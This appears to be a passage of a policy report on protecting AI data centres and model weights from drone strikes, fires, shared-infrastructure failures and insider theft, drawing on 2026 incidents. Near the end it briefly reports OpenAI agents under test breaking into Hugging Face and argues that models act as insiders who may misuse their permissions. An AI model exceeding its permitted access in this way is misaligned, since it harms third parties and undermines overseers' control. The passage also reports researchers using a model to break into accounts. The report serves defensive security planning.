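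On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centres meant to keep working when another zone fails. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the company as saying that most customers had restored their operations in other regions from backups or from data that remained accessible. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

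These sites could have done well in an ordinary audit. They had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, along with duplicate power, water and network connections. The zones in each AWS region lie within 100 km of each other, far enough apart to survive most fires and floods but all within reach of the same drones. AWS said that the damage to several zones in Bahrain was more than its spare capacity could handle. An auditor could have anticipated this by asking what each customer would lose if the whole region closed.

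### Yandex's sites in Russia, October 2026

Seven months later, Ukrainian drones hit three of the five large data centres run by Yandex, Russia's biggest technology company. They struck Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on the night of 10 October. Sasovo reportedly held two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers, and the third was in Vladimir. Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres since late September, damaging or destroying sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

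The data centre may not have been the only target at Sasovo. It stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defence industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reported that either or both could have been the target. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strike, but he said Ukraine was responding to attacks on its own data centres. An auditor should have noted the factory in any case, because a drone aimed at it could miss and hit the data centre.

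At Vladimir, the regional governor reported a fire at the data centre and an evacuation of the nearest homes. Two substations shut down, leaving about 5,000 people without power (UA.News' *Drones attacked Yandex's third data center in Russia*). The local emergency services therefore had to deal with the fire, evacuation and blackout at once. Satellite images published by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty showed hits on five of the site's nine buildings (Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*).

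Yandex restored some key services by 12 October, but Russian media expected repairs to take months. A person familiar with Yandex's systems told the Russian news outlet The Bell that losing one data centre would not necessarily be critical, but losing three could threaten core services. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* repeats that comment and quotes an expert who blamed the company's vulnerability on building its data centres for peacetime.

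Yandex hasn't said what happened to the supercomputers, but T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication, attributed much of the damage to cooling systems that drew in soot with the outside air. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which relays T-invariant's investigation. The explanation is plausible, though Yandex hasn't confirmed it. The Strasbourg fire had already shown another danger of an open cooling design. An operator could test for the soot problem by checking whether the vents close when smoke appears outside the building.

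The machines were small by frontier standards. The one in Vladimir had 1,088 chips of a 2020 design, about 0.5% as many as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes will probably have little effect on the global AI race but will set Russia back, because export controls make the chips hard to replace. An auditor who ranked these sites by chip count alone would have put them too low, because a small cluster that its owner can't replace may need more protection than a larger, replaceable one.

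### Why guards could not have stopped the drones

Site guards train to stop people at fences and doors. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 5 km in 100 seconds, while the strictest rule for classified rooms gives guards five minutes to respond to an alarm. Even if guards reached the right building sooner, they would need a way to bring the drone down.

Local police can close roads, help with an evacuation and look for whoever launched a small drone nearby, but few departments have equipment that would work against a long-range attack drone. Jamming, the usual method against small drones, breaks the radio link to the operator or disrupts satellite navigation. It may not stop a drone that follows a stored route without using either, and it does nothing against a cruise missile.

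Armed forces have better weapons but can still miss drones. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports that Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 479 Ukrainian drones over 16 regions on the night of the Vladimir strike. Even if the number is accurate, enough got through to close the data centre. If air defences have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each drone, and each interception is independent, an attacker who sends 20 drones at one site has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If they have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each drone, the attacker's chance falls to 18 per cent.

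Warnings weren't enough to protect data centres either. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports that the Kremlin had ordered operators to prepare for drone attacks before October. An operator that has been warned can move data, check backups and shelter staff, but it can't create an air defence unit.

### Who may disable a drone over an American data centre

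American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down may commit a federal crime. Jamming is also generally illegal for private companies, because it can interfere with other people's communications. In 2018 Congress allowed the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to disable drones that threaten certain sites and events. Separate laws cover particular military and nuclear sites. State and local police had no such power of their own until late 2025.

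In December 2025, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence law. State and local police may now disable a drone that poses a credible threat to places the act covers, if the officers have completed federal training and use approved equipment. The act did not extend this power to private guards or data centre owners.

| Who | Power to disable a drone over a private data centre |
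|---|---|
| The operator's guards | None; they can watch for drones, warn staff and call the authorities |
| State and local police | Since December 2025, with federal training, approved equipment and a credible threat to a covered place |
| Departments of Homeland Security and Justice | Since 2018, if the site or event falls within their legal mission |
| Armed forces | Routine powers cover certain military sites; defending other sites from a foreign attack would need orders from the national command |

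A presidential order of June 2025 directed the Federal Aviation Administration to propose a rule letting owners of critical sites request limits on drone flights overhead. Such limits would make it easier to prosecute a careless hobbyist or a spy taking photographs, but they would not physically stop an attack.

In 2026 the main obstacle for many sites therefore became practical rather than legal. The first large federal grants for counter-drone equipment went to states hosting World Cup matches, and a rural sheriff may have no trained officers. If the nearest ones are two hours away, they are of little use against a drone already over the roof. An auditor should record which agency may act at a site, how many qualified officers it has, where they keep the equipment, and whether they would be on duty at night. Guards' equipment also needs a legal check, because even some detection systems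 can break privacy law if they read the signals between a drone and its operator.

### Air defence and deterrence

Emily Harding of CSIS argues that companies need the government's help because they have no armies or air defences of their own. She wants the US government to declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, without specifying which companies. She also proposes that the government share more intelligence with them and consider acting as a backup insurer if ordinary policies exclude acts of war.

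The CSIS proposal is deliberately vague about which sites it covers, because an attacker who doesn't know may leave all of them alone. But the vagueness could also lead an ally or an operator to rely on protection that never comes. CSIS wants the government to meet the first test of the policy with decisive force, which could draw the country into a wider war over a commercial building. The Gulf strikes give some reason to doubt that American power alone is enough of a deterrent, because Iran attacked countries that already hosted American bases. They don't disprove the proposal, though, because Washington had made no explicit promise of this kind about data centres.

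Air defence requires many trained people as well as weapons. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock requires a staff of 35 if each works 48 hours a week. At a hypothetical $100,000 each, they would cost $3.5 million a year, which is little for the owner of a large training site. But 30 sites would need 1,050 trained people, and in a war the same people and interceptors might be needed to protect cities and airfields. Placing a military unit beside a data centre could also make the site look like a military target.

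In August 2026, President Putin gave the state the power to take control of critically important infrastructure that it judges poorly protected against drones, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The threat of a takeover gives owners a reason to spend money on protection, but it doesn't produce more air defences, and the drone strikes on Yandex came only two months later.

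### Hardening

Hardening makes a building more likely to survive a hit or a fire, and some of the measures are ordinary fire safety. OVHcloud decided to raise the fire resistance of many internal barriers from 60 to 120 minutes and to put battery rooms in separate buildings where possible. Both changes would also limit the spread of a fire started by a drone strike.

Protection from the strike itself costs more. Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. That may be practical for a ministry's records, but a large AI site gives off hundreds of megawatts of heat, which its cooling equipment has to release above ground. An attacker could hit the coolers, generators or substation instead of the buried chips. At Vladimir, damage to substations also cut power to part of the city. If a shelter for Damson, the invented 900 MW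 site from earlier sections, added 5 per cent to its cost of $34 billion, the owner would pay $1.7 billion and still have equipment exposed outside.

Secrecy is cheaper but works poorly for such large buildings. Yandex removed the locations of its data centres in four Russian regions from its own maps after the strikes, but anyone interested had probably saved them by then.

### Dispersal

Copying data to another region is the cheaper way to disperse it. Amazon customers who had such copies recovered, while South Korean civil servants who had none lost their files. An AI developer could use a backup to preserve a model's weights and the checkpoints of an unfinished training run, but the backup site would need the same protection against theft as the original.

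Duplicating the chips is expensive. To keep 900 MW available after losing any one site, Damson's owner could build three sites of 450 MW. The extra 450 MW would cost about $17 billion at Epoch's assumed $38 billion per gigawatt. With four sites of 300 MW, the extra cost would fall to about $11 billion, but the owner would have four sites to guard and four fire services to prepare. The developer would also have to make training work across long distances, or accept that a strike would stop the run until engineers had moved it.

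Spare capacity only helps if the attacker can't reach it. Yandex had five large sites, and within four days drones shut down two of them completely and a third partially. A developer planning for a war would need to put at least one site outside the range of the likely weapons, or in a country the attacker has reason not to attack.

### Keeping sensitive work out of exposed regions

Building elsewhere is the simplest way for data centre operators to avoid a regional war. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Stargate UAE, a planned ten-square-mile AI campus, is under review, and that insurance for such assets in the Gulf has become more expensive. In October 2026, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. AWS still plans to replace its damaged equipment because it has customers in the region, and leaving would slow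 their connections and forfeit the investments it has already made.

Keeping only the newest models out of the Gulf would be a compromise, but the host country might object to paying for a large campus that never received them. The company would also have to keep enforcing the rule when a valuable customer asked for an exception.

Moving data centres home doesn't fully protect them either. The Modern War Institute expects data centres inside the United States or China to have some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. That is probably right for long-range missile strikes, which would invite retaliation from a nuclear power. But Russia is also a nuclear power, and drones reached Yandex's sites hundreds of kilometres inside it. Some Russian businesses are now talking to their government about using data centres in friendly countries, while American planners are considering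 bringing sensitive work back from abroad. In both cases, the safer location depends on who the enemy is and what it can reach.

For most American sites, the best first purchases seem to be backups in another region, automatic extinguishing and a quick way to cut the power. These would help after an attack and also after an accident, which can happen at any site. Air defence and underground data halls make sense only where an attack is likely enough to justify them.

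### How likely is an attack elsewhere?

If a package of protection for Damson cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of an attack that destroys the site, it would save, on average, half of that chance multiplied by $34 billion. It would therefore pay for itself in avoided damage only if the chance of such an attack without the package were above about 0.6 per cent a year, and nobody has measured that chance.

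The attacks mentioned in these accounts damaged about 17 data centres in 2026, including the Ukrainian ones, an Oracle site in Dubai and a bank's data centre in Tehran. The Modern War Institute puts the number of data centres in the world at more than 10,000, so the average chance of damage was at most about 0.17 per cent. But all 17 were in a country at war or within range of one, so the average is much too low for a site in Kyiv and may be much too high for one in Iowa. The cases show that a state with long-range drones can close a data centre, but not whether any state would risk doing so in America during peacetime.

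Published cases also give a distorted picture of fires, even though fires happen in peacetime. An operator whose sprinklers put out a battery fire in ten minutes has little reason to announce it, whereas a fire that takes millions of websites offline gets an official investigation. The Strasbourg report is good evidence of what went wrong in that building, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how often extinguishing systems succeed.

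Operators and insurers could supply some of the missing numbers without naming any site. Each year they could publish the number of battery fires, the share that automatic systems put out, and the number of confirmed drone flights over their buildings, along with how many sites each total covers. Without the number of sites, a rise in reported fires could mean that batteries were becoming more dangerous or only that companies had built more data centres.

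## What coverage audits miss

Even with good statistics on fires and attacks, an auditor can apply every method correctly and still pass a site that has a serious gap. The list of sites may be out of date, or several sites may rely on the same crew or water main. A thief may also be someone with daily authorized access to the site.

### Copies and sites missing from the list

A list of weight stores can become incomplete when weights are copied to an existing building. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute its proprietary, unreleased weights outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer. The two statements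 are compatible because the first covered only unreleased weights and o3 was already on sale by August 2025, but an auditor relying on the first would have had no reason to check Los Alamos.

*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reported, in a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, that an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the site in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. An audit based on a list of buildings would have missed the weights during that journey.

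Los Alamos is presumably much better guarded than an ordinary office. Copies in backups or on staff machines are more worrying, because perhaps nobody has decided how to protect them. RAND (2024) recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, which it considers a prerequisite for many other security measures. An auditor can then start from the developer's record of copies instead of a list of buildings, and check where each copy is, when it was made and when it was deleted.

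Comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many stores are missing from both. Suppose a developer's register contains 20 stores and a search of its network finds 15, of which 12 are also in the register. The search found 60 per cent of the registered stores. If it was equally good at finding unregistered ones, the total is 15 ÷ 0.6, or 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two stores are still missing. More could be missing, because the register might omit a spare drive in a drawer, which the network search could also miss.

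Sites under construction are easier to find, but an auditor may leave them out because they aren't running yet. Amazon's Jerome Township building wasn't yet running when it caught fire. Auditors could list each site when the developer applies for a permit, with separate dates for the start of construction, the arrival of the first chips and full power. The response capacity the site needs would change at each date. A building site with hundreds of workers needs rescue and medical crews long before it stores any model weights.

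A lease can hide a tenant even when the building is on the list. A regulator could confidentially ask landlords which rooms they rent to AI companies, and ask developers which rooms they use to run their models. An inspector would then visit any room that only one side reported. This wouldn't catch a tenant who sublets to a developer if neither of them reports it.

Rankings also age quickly, because the record for computing power at a single site has been doubling every seven months. Stolen weights lose value too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power. An auditor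 could set every ranking to expire after perhaps six months, and redo it sooner if a new model arrives or a tenant changes.

### One crew, three sites

Rowan County is an invented county with three AI sites, Maple, Oak and Pine. Each needs two fire crews within 15 minutes. The county has two crews, and both can reach any of the sites in 12 minutes.

| | Maple | Oak | Pine | Whole county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
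| Crews needed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 if all three sites have an incident at once |
| Crews within 15 minutes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Pass | Cover for one site at a time |

The same two county crews cover all three sites, so an auditor who adds up the crews available to each site counts six instead of two. Every incident takes both crews, so the county can serve only one site at a time and would need four crews to serve two at once.

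This hardly matters on an ordinary day. Suppose each site calls out both crews ten times a year, for three hours each time, and the calls are independent. The other two sites would keep the crews busy for 60 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the crews would be unavailable for about 0.7 per cent of Maple's calls. Across all three sites, the crews would be unavailable for roughly one call every five years.

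A long fire would be much more serious. Responders stayed at the Jerome Township fire for 36 hours. Oak and Pine would have no cover for a day and a half if Rowan County's crews stayed that long at Maple. A storm or an attack that started fires at all three sites would leave two of them without a crew from the start. The earlier formula for busy crews doesn't capture this either, because it assumes independence.

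Several large fires can happen at once. Fire Engineering's *Mutual Aid Does Not Need to Be a Mutual Mess* describes four simultaneous four-alarm fires in Union City, New Jersey, each serious enough for repeated calls for reinforcements. Union City received rare help from New York City. Few rural counties have a neighbour that size, and even a large neighbour may not have crews to spare. A fire captain in Toledo, Ohio, the largest city in its area, told Fire Engineering that Toledo had historically received more help from surrounding communities than it gave.

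Wisconsin fire departments report whether they gave or received aid so that the state doesn't count the same incident twice, according to Wisconsin DSPS, which collects the records. An auditor can avoid double-counting capacity in a similar way, by listing each crew once with all the sites that rely on it. In Rowan County, both crews would be listed with three sites. The auditor can then check which combinations of sites the crews could serve at the same time.

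A mutual aid agreement may also guarantee less help than it seems to. The State of New Hampshire's *All Hazards Mobilization Plan* reproduces a law under which a town "may authorize" its fire department to help another town but does not have to. An auditor should therefore ask whether the neighbouring town has authorized its fire department to help and how often the department has declined a request.

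Some responders are close enough to help but lack the training or equipment to do the job. Suppose 20 firefighters are near a site, 12 have trained for battery fires, and 10 have breathing apparatus. The number who have both could be from 2 to 10, so the auditor needs a roster that shows each person's training and equipment. Police officers who may have to disable a drone need the same check.

### Shared substations, water mains and fibre routes

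A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several things that seemed separate. A site's own audit may not reveal this risk, because the substation outside its fence belongs to someone else and also serves other sites.

Suppose the Maple, Oak and Pine sites each have a 3 per cent chance of a long outage in any year. If the causes are independent, the chance that all three have one in the same year is 0.03³, or about one in 37,000. Now suppose that one percentage point of each site's risk comes from a substation they share. The chance of losing all three is then about one in 100, about 370 times higher. An auditor who adds up or averages the three risks would miss this difference, because the expected number of sites with an outage is 0.09 a year in both cases.

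The difference matters most when one site is the backup for another. Hospitals that use software at Maple might plan to switch to Pine if Maple goes offline. Separate audits of the two sites could find that this plan works, even though a single failure at their shared substation would take both offline.

If the same water main supplies the cooling system and the hydrants, a burst pipe could force the machines to shut down and leave firefighters short of water. Network cables are harder to check, because two telecoms companies may rent fibre in the same trench. An operator with contracts with both companies could lose both connections in a single digging accident.

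Auditors could correct this by adapting the CIP-014 test for critical substations. They would list every supply, road and crew that the sites share, then take each in turn and work out what capacity each site would lose if it failed. Each shared item would then be added to the ranking according to everything that depends on it. In Rowan County, the substation would rank above any single site, even though nobody trains a model there. The main difficulty is getting the information, since utilities rarely share detailed maps and an operator may not know which trench its cables use.

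In May 2026, CISA published CI Fortify, guidance that tells utilities and other infrastructure operators to prepare for a conflict in which they lose outside connections and can't rely on outside help. They should plan to operate safely "for weeks to months while isolated", according to a commentary in the trade magazine POWER by JP Castellanos, a director at the security company Binary Defense. He writes that most utilities overestimate how isolated their systems are, and that audits often find undisclosed connections.

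Castellanos gives no figures, and his company has an interest in selling security work, but an operator can test the claim. During planned maintenance, engineers can cut a system's outside connections and see what stops. They should also try restarting it while it is disconnected, because CISA warns that recovery may depend on a licensing server or a connection to the business network. A data centre with intact machines and complete backups could still be unable to restart if it can't verify its software licences.

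### Insiders and remote intruders

Nearby guards are little help against someone who already has permission to be inside. On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) reports that prosecutors said he had uploaded company files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The more than 1,000 files that left Google's systems concerned the design of AI supercomputers, not model weights, but Ding used ordinary credentials and approved tools, so an alarm on a door or a fence would not have detected the theft.

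On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The charge is still an allegation. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said the case showed the need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. An audit based on a list of weight stores wouldn't normally cover a conference room.

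The information in such a room can be valuable even if it includes no weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These insights are in code, documents and people's heads, so a company can't collect them in one guarded building. They can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A cap on outgoing data low enough to make copying 2 TB of weights take a year would still let a 50-kilobyte document out in less than a second.

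Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated threats involving people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are judgements rather than incident counts, but the two cases show that such threats do occur. RAND's SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company can therefore meet SL2 with little protection against its own staff.

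An auditor can measure the problem by counting the people who could copy the weights alone. If each of them has a one in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is about 5 per cent with 500 people and about 0.5 per cent with 50. Requiring two people to approve every transfer would reduce the number who can act alone to zero, as long as the software enforces the rule and nobody can approve their own request. A recruiter could still approach both people, so the remaining risk is hard to calculate.

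Intruders can reach a lab's internal systems remotely, without a pass to enter its sites. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI thanked the researchers and took steps to prevent similar attacks. OpenAI said the repository contained no model weights. In late October, another company, Cathedral Systems, claimed to have reached internal discussions of sensitive model details at Anthropic. Anthropic's account of the stolen data mentioned only business contacts and basic user records.

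AI models can also act as intruders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing tests broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A year earlier, Thiergart had argued that developers should treat models as a new kind of insider, since a model runs inside the data centre and may have access to its systems. Neither a fence sensor nor a guard beside the rack can detect a model misusing its permissions.

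Some attackers travel to a target that isn't on the auditor's list. In April 2026, a man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, setting a gate alight, and then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that nobody was injured. An audit limited to data centres would have omitted both addresses. It makes sense to add offices, as well as the homes of people whom an attacker might threaten to gain access to a site, if those people consent. The home addresses need even stricter secrecy than the rest of the list.

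### The dispute over disclosure

An auditor who finds a gap has to decide whom to tell. A public list of gaps would help attackers, but if the list stays secret, voters can't judge whether their town needs another fire station, and firefighters may learn about a hazard only when they meet it. The Ohio fire chief who had 20 minutes to read a power plant's emergency plans faced that problem.

American power-grid regulators have argued for years about how much to disclose about security violations. In 2019, staff at NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proposed publishing the name of every company that broke the grid's security rules, while withholding details that could help someone plan an attack. According to FERC (2020), the staffs thought this would balance security with transparency and reduce accidental leaks. They abandoned the plan in 2020 and decided to keep the names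 confidential too.

Duke Energy said that disclosure could create physical and cyber security risks, but this general statement doesn't show that naming a company has ever led to an attack. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the utilities' warnings were sensationalist. He told Utility Dive that there was no reported increase in cyberattacks on Duke or Pacific Gas & Electric after news broke in 2019 that they had been fined for violations. This is weak evidence, because it concerns only two companies and utilities don't announce every attack.

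Michael Mabee, who campaigns for disclosure, argues on michaelmabee.info that withholding violators' names increases the incentive for bad behaviour. His argument is strongest when a company can fix the problem quickly and would be embarrassed not to. It is weaker for a rural fire department that can't afford more crews, although publicity might help the department get funding.

Secrecy is worth less when an attacker could find the information anyway. Anyone with a map can estimate how long a fire engine takes to reach a data centre, so hiding that figure gives little protection. Outsiders would have more trouble discovering a broken alarm or an unguarded door. An auditor could therefore publish approximate travel times and the number of firefighters on duty, but keep faults in the site's defences confidential until the operator has repaired them.

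Regulators of power grids and nuclear plants already use several arrangements that would also suit AI sites.

| Arrangement | Existing example | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | FERC lets people with a legitimate need see restricted grid information if they sign a confidentiality agreement | Very little | More readers mean more chances of a leak |
| Aggregate reporting | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports overall results of staged attacks to Congress | How common failures are | Residents can't tell whether their local site has a problem |
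| Independent review | An unaffiliated reviewer checks each power company's list of critical substations | Only what the reviewer or regulator chooses to publish | The reviewer may depend on the industry for work |

Of these, only tiered access gives a fire crew a usable plan. The confidentiality agreement could also let the chief tell the town council how many more firefighters the department needs without explaining what is inside the building.

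Aggregate figures can unintentionally reveal which site has a gap. If a report lists gaps at 12 of 40 sites one year and 13 of 41 the next, and the only change was one new site, readers can infer that the new site has a gap. Regulators can reduce this risk by publishing totals only for large groups and by waiting to update them until several sites have changed.

An independent reviewer can examine evidence that the public never sees, which could reassure people who don't trust a secret audit. The reviewer of an AI site should not be the company that designed its security. A regulator could choose the reviewer, and the operator could pay. The public statement could be just "adequate" or "not yet adequate", with a date for the next review. But an operator would have good reason to resist publication of a "not yet adequate" result before it had time to fix the problem.

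### When funding depends on the score

A score that helps an auditor decide where to look can become less useful once a company or town is paid to improve it. Suppose fire crews take 16, 17 and 40 minutes to reach three sites, and a site passes if they arrive within 15. The county can afford only one of two projects. Better roads would cut the first two times by three minutes each, so both sites would pass. A new station would cut the third time to 20 minutes, but that site would still fail. A county that receives a grant for every pass would improve the roads, although the station would save far more time at the site with the longest wait.

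Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a certain security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Cheaper power could be a strong incentive. At a hypothetical $50 per megawatt-hour, a 900 MW site running at full load all year would spend about $394 million on electricity, so a 10 per cent discount would be worth $39 million a year. The company would get the discount by satisfying its assessor, even if its security improved less than the assessment suggested.

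If companies could earn exemptions from building regulations by meeting RAND's security levels, a company might get relief from fire rules by hiring more guards, because the levels don't measure fire cover. Thiergart doesn't specify which regulations she has in mind, and a government could avoid this problem by not exempting companies from fire safety rules.

RAND itself warns that an overly prescriptive framework may shift an organisation's attention from its own needs to a fixed set of requirements. Nobody appears to have documented this at an AI site, where such scores are still new, but the leaked guard test at Y-12 showed that a good result can become easier to get without any improvement in security.

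Scoring can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that reports 20 weight stores, two of them badly protected, gets 90 per cent. If it leaves those two off the list, it gets 100. To remove that advantage, a regulator could give a developer 90 days to fix any store it reports voluntarily before the store counts towards its score, and impose a much larger penalty for a store that inspectors find first. Grants could also pay for every minute cut from response times at the slowest sites, with outsiders measuring the times on unannounced dates.
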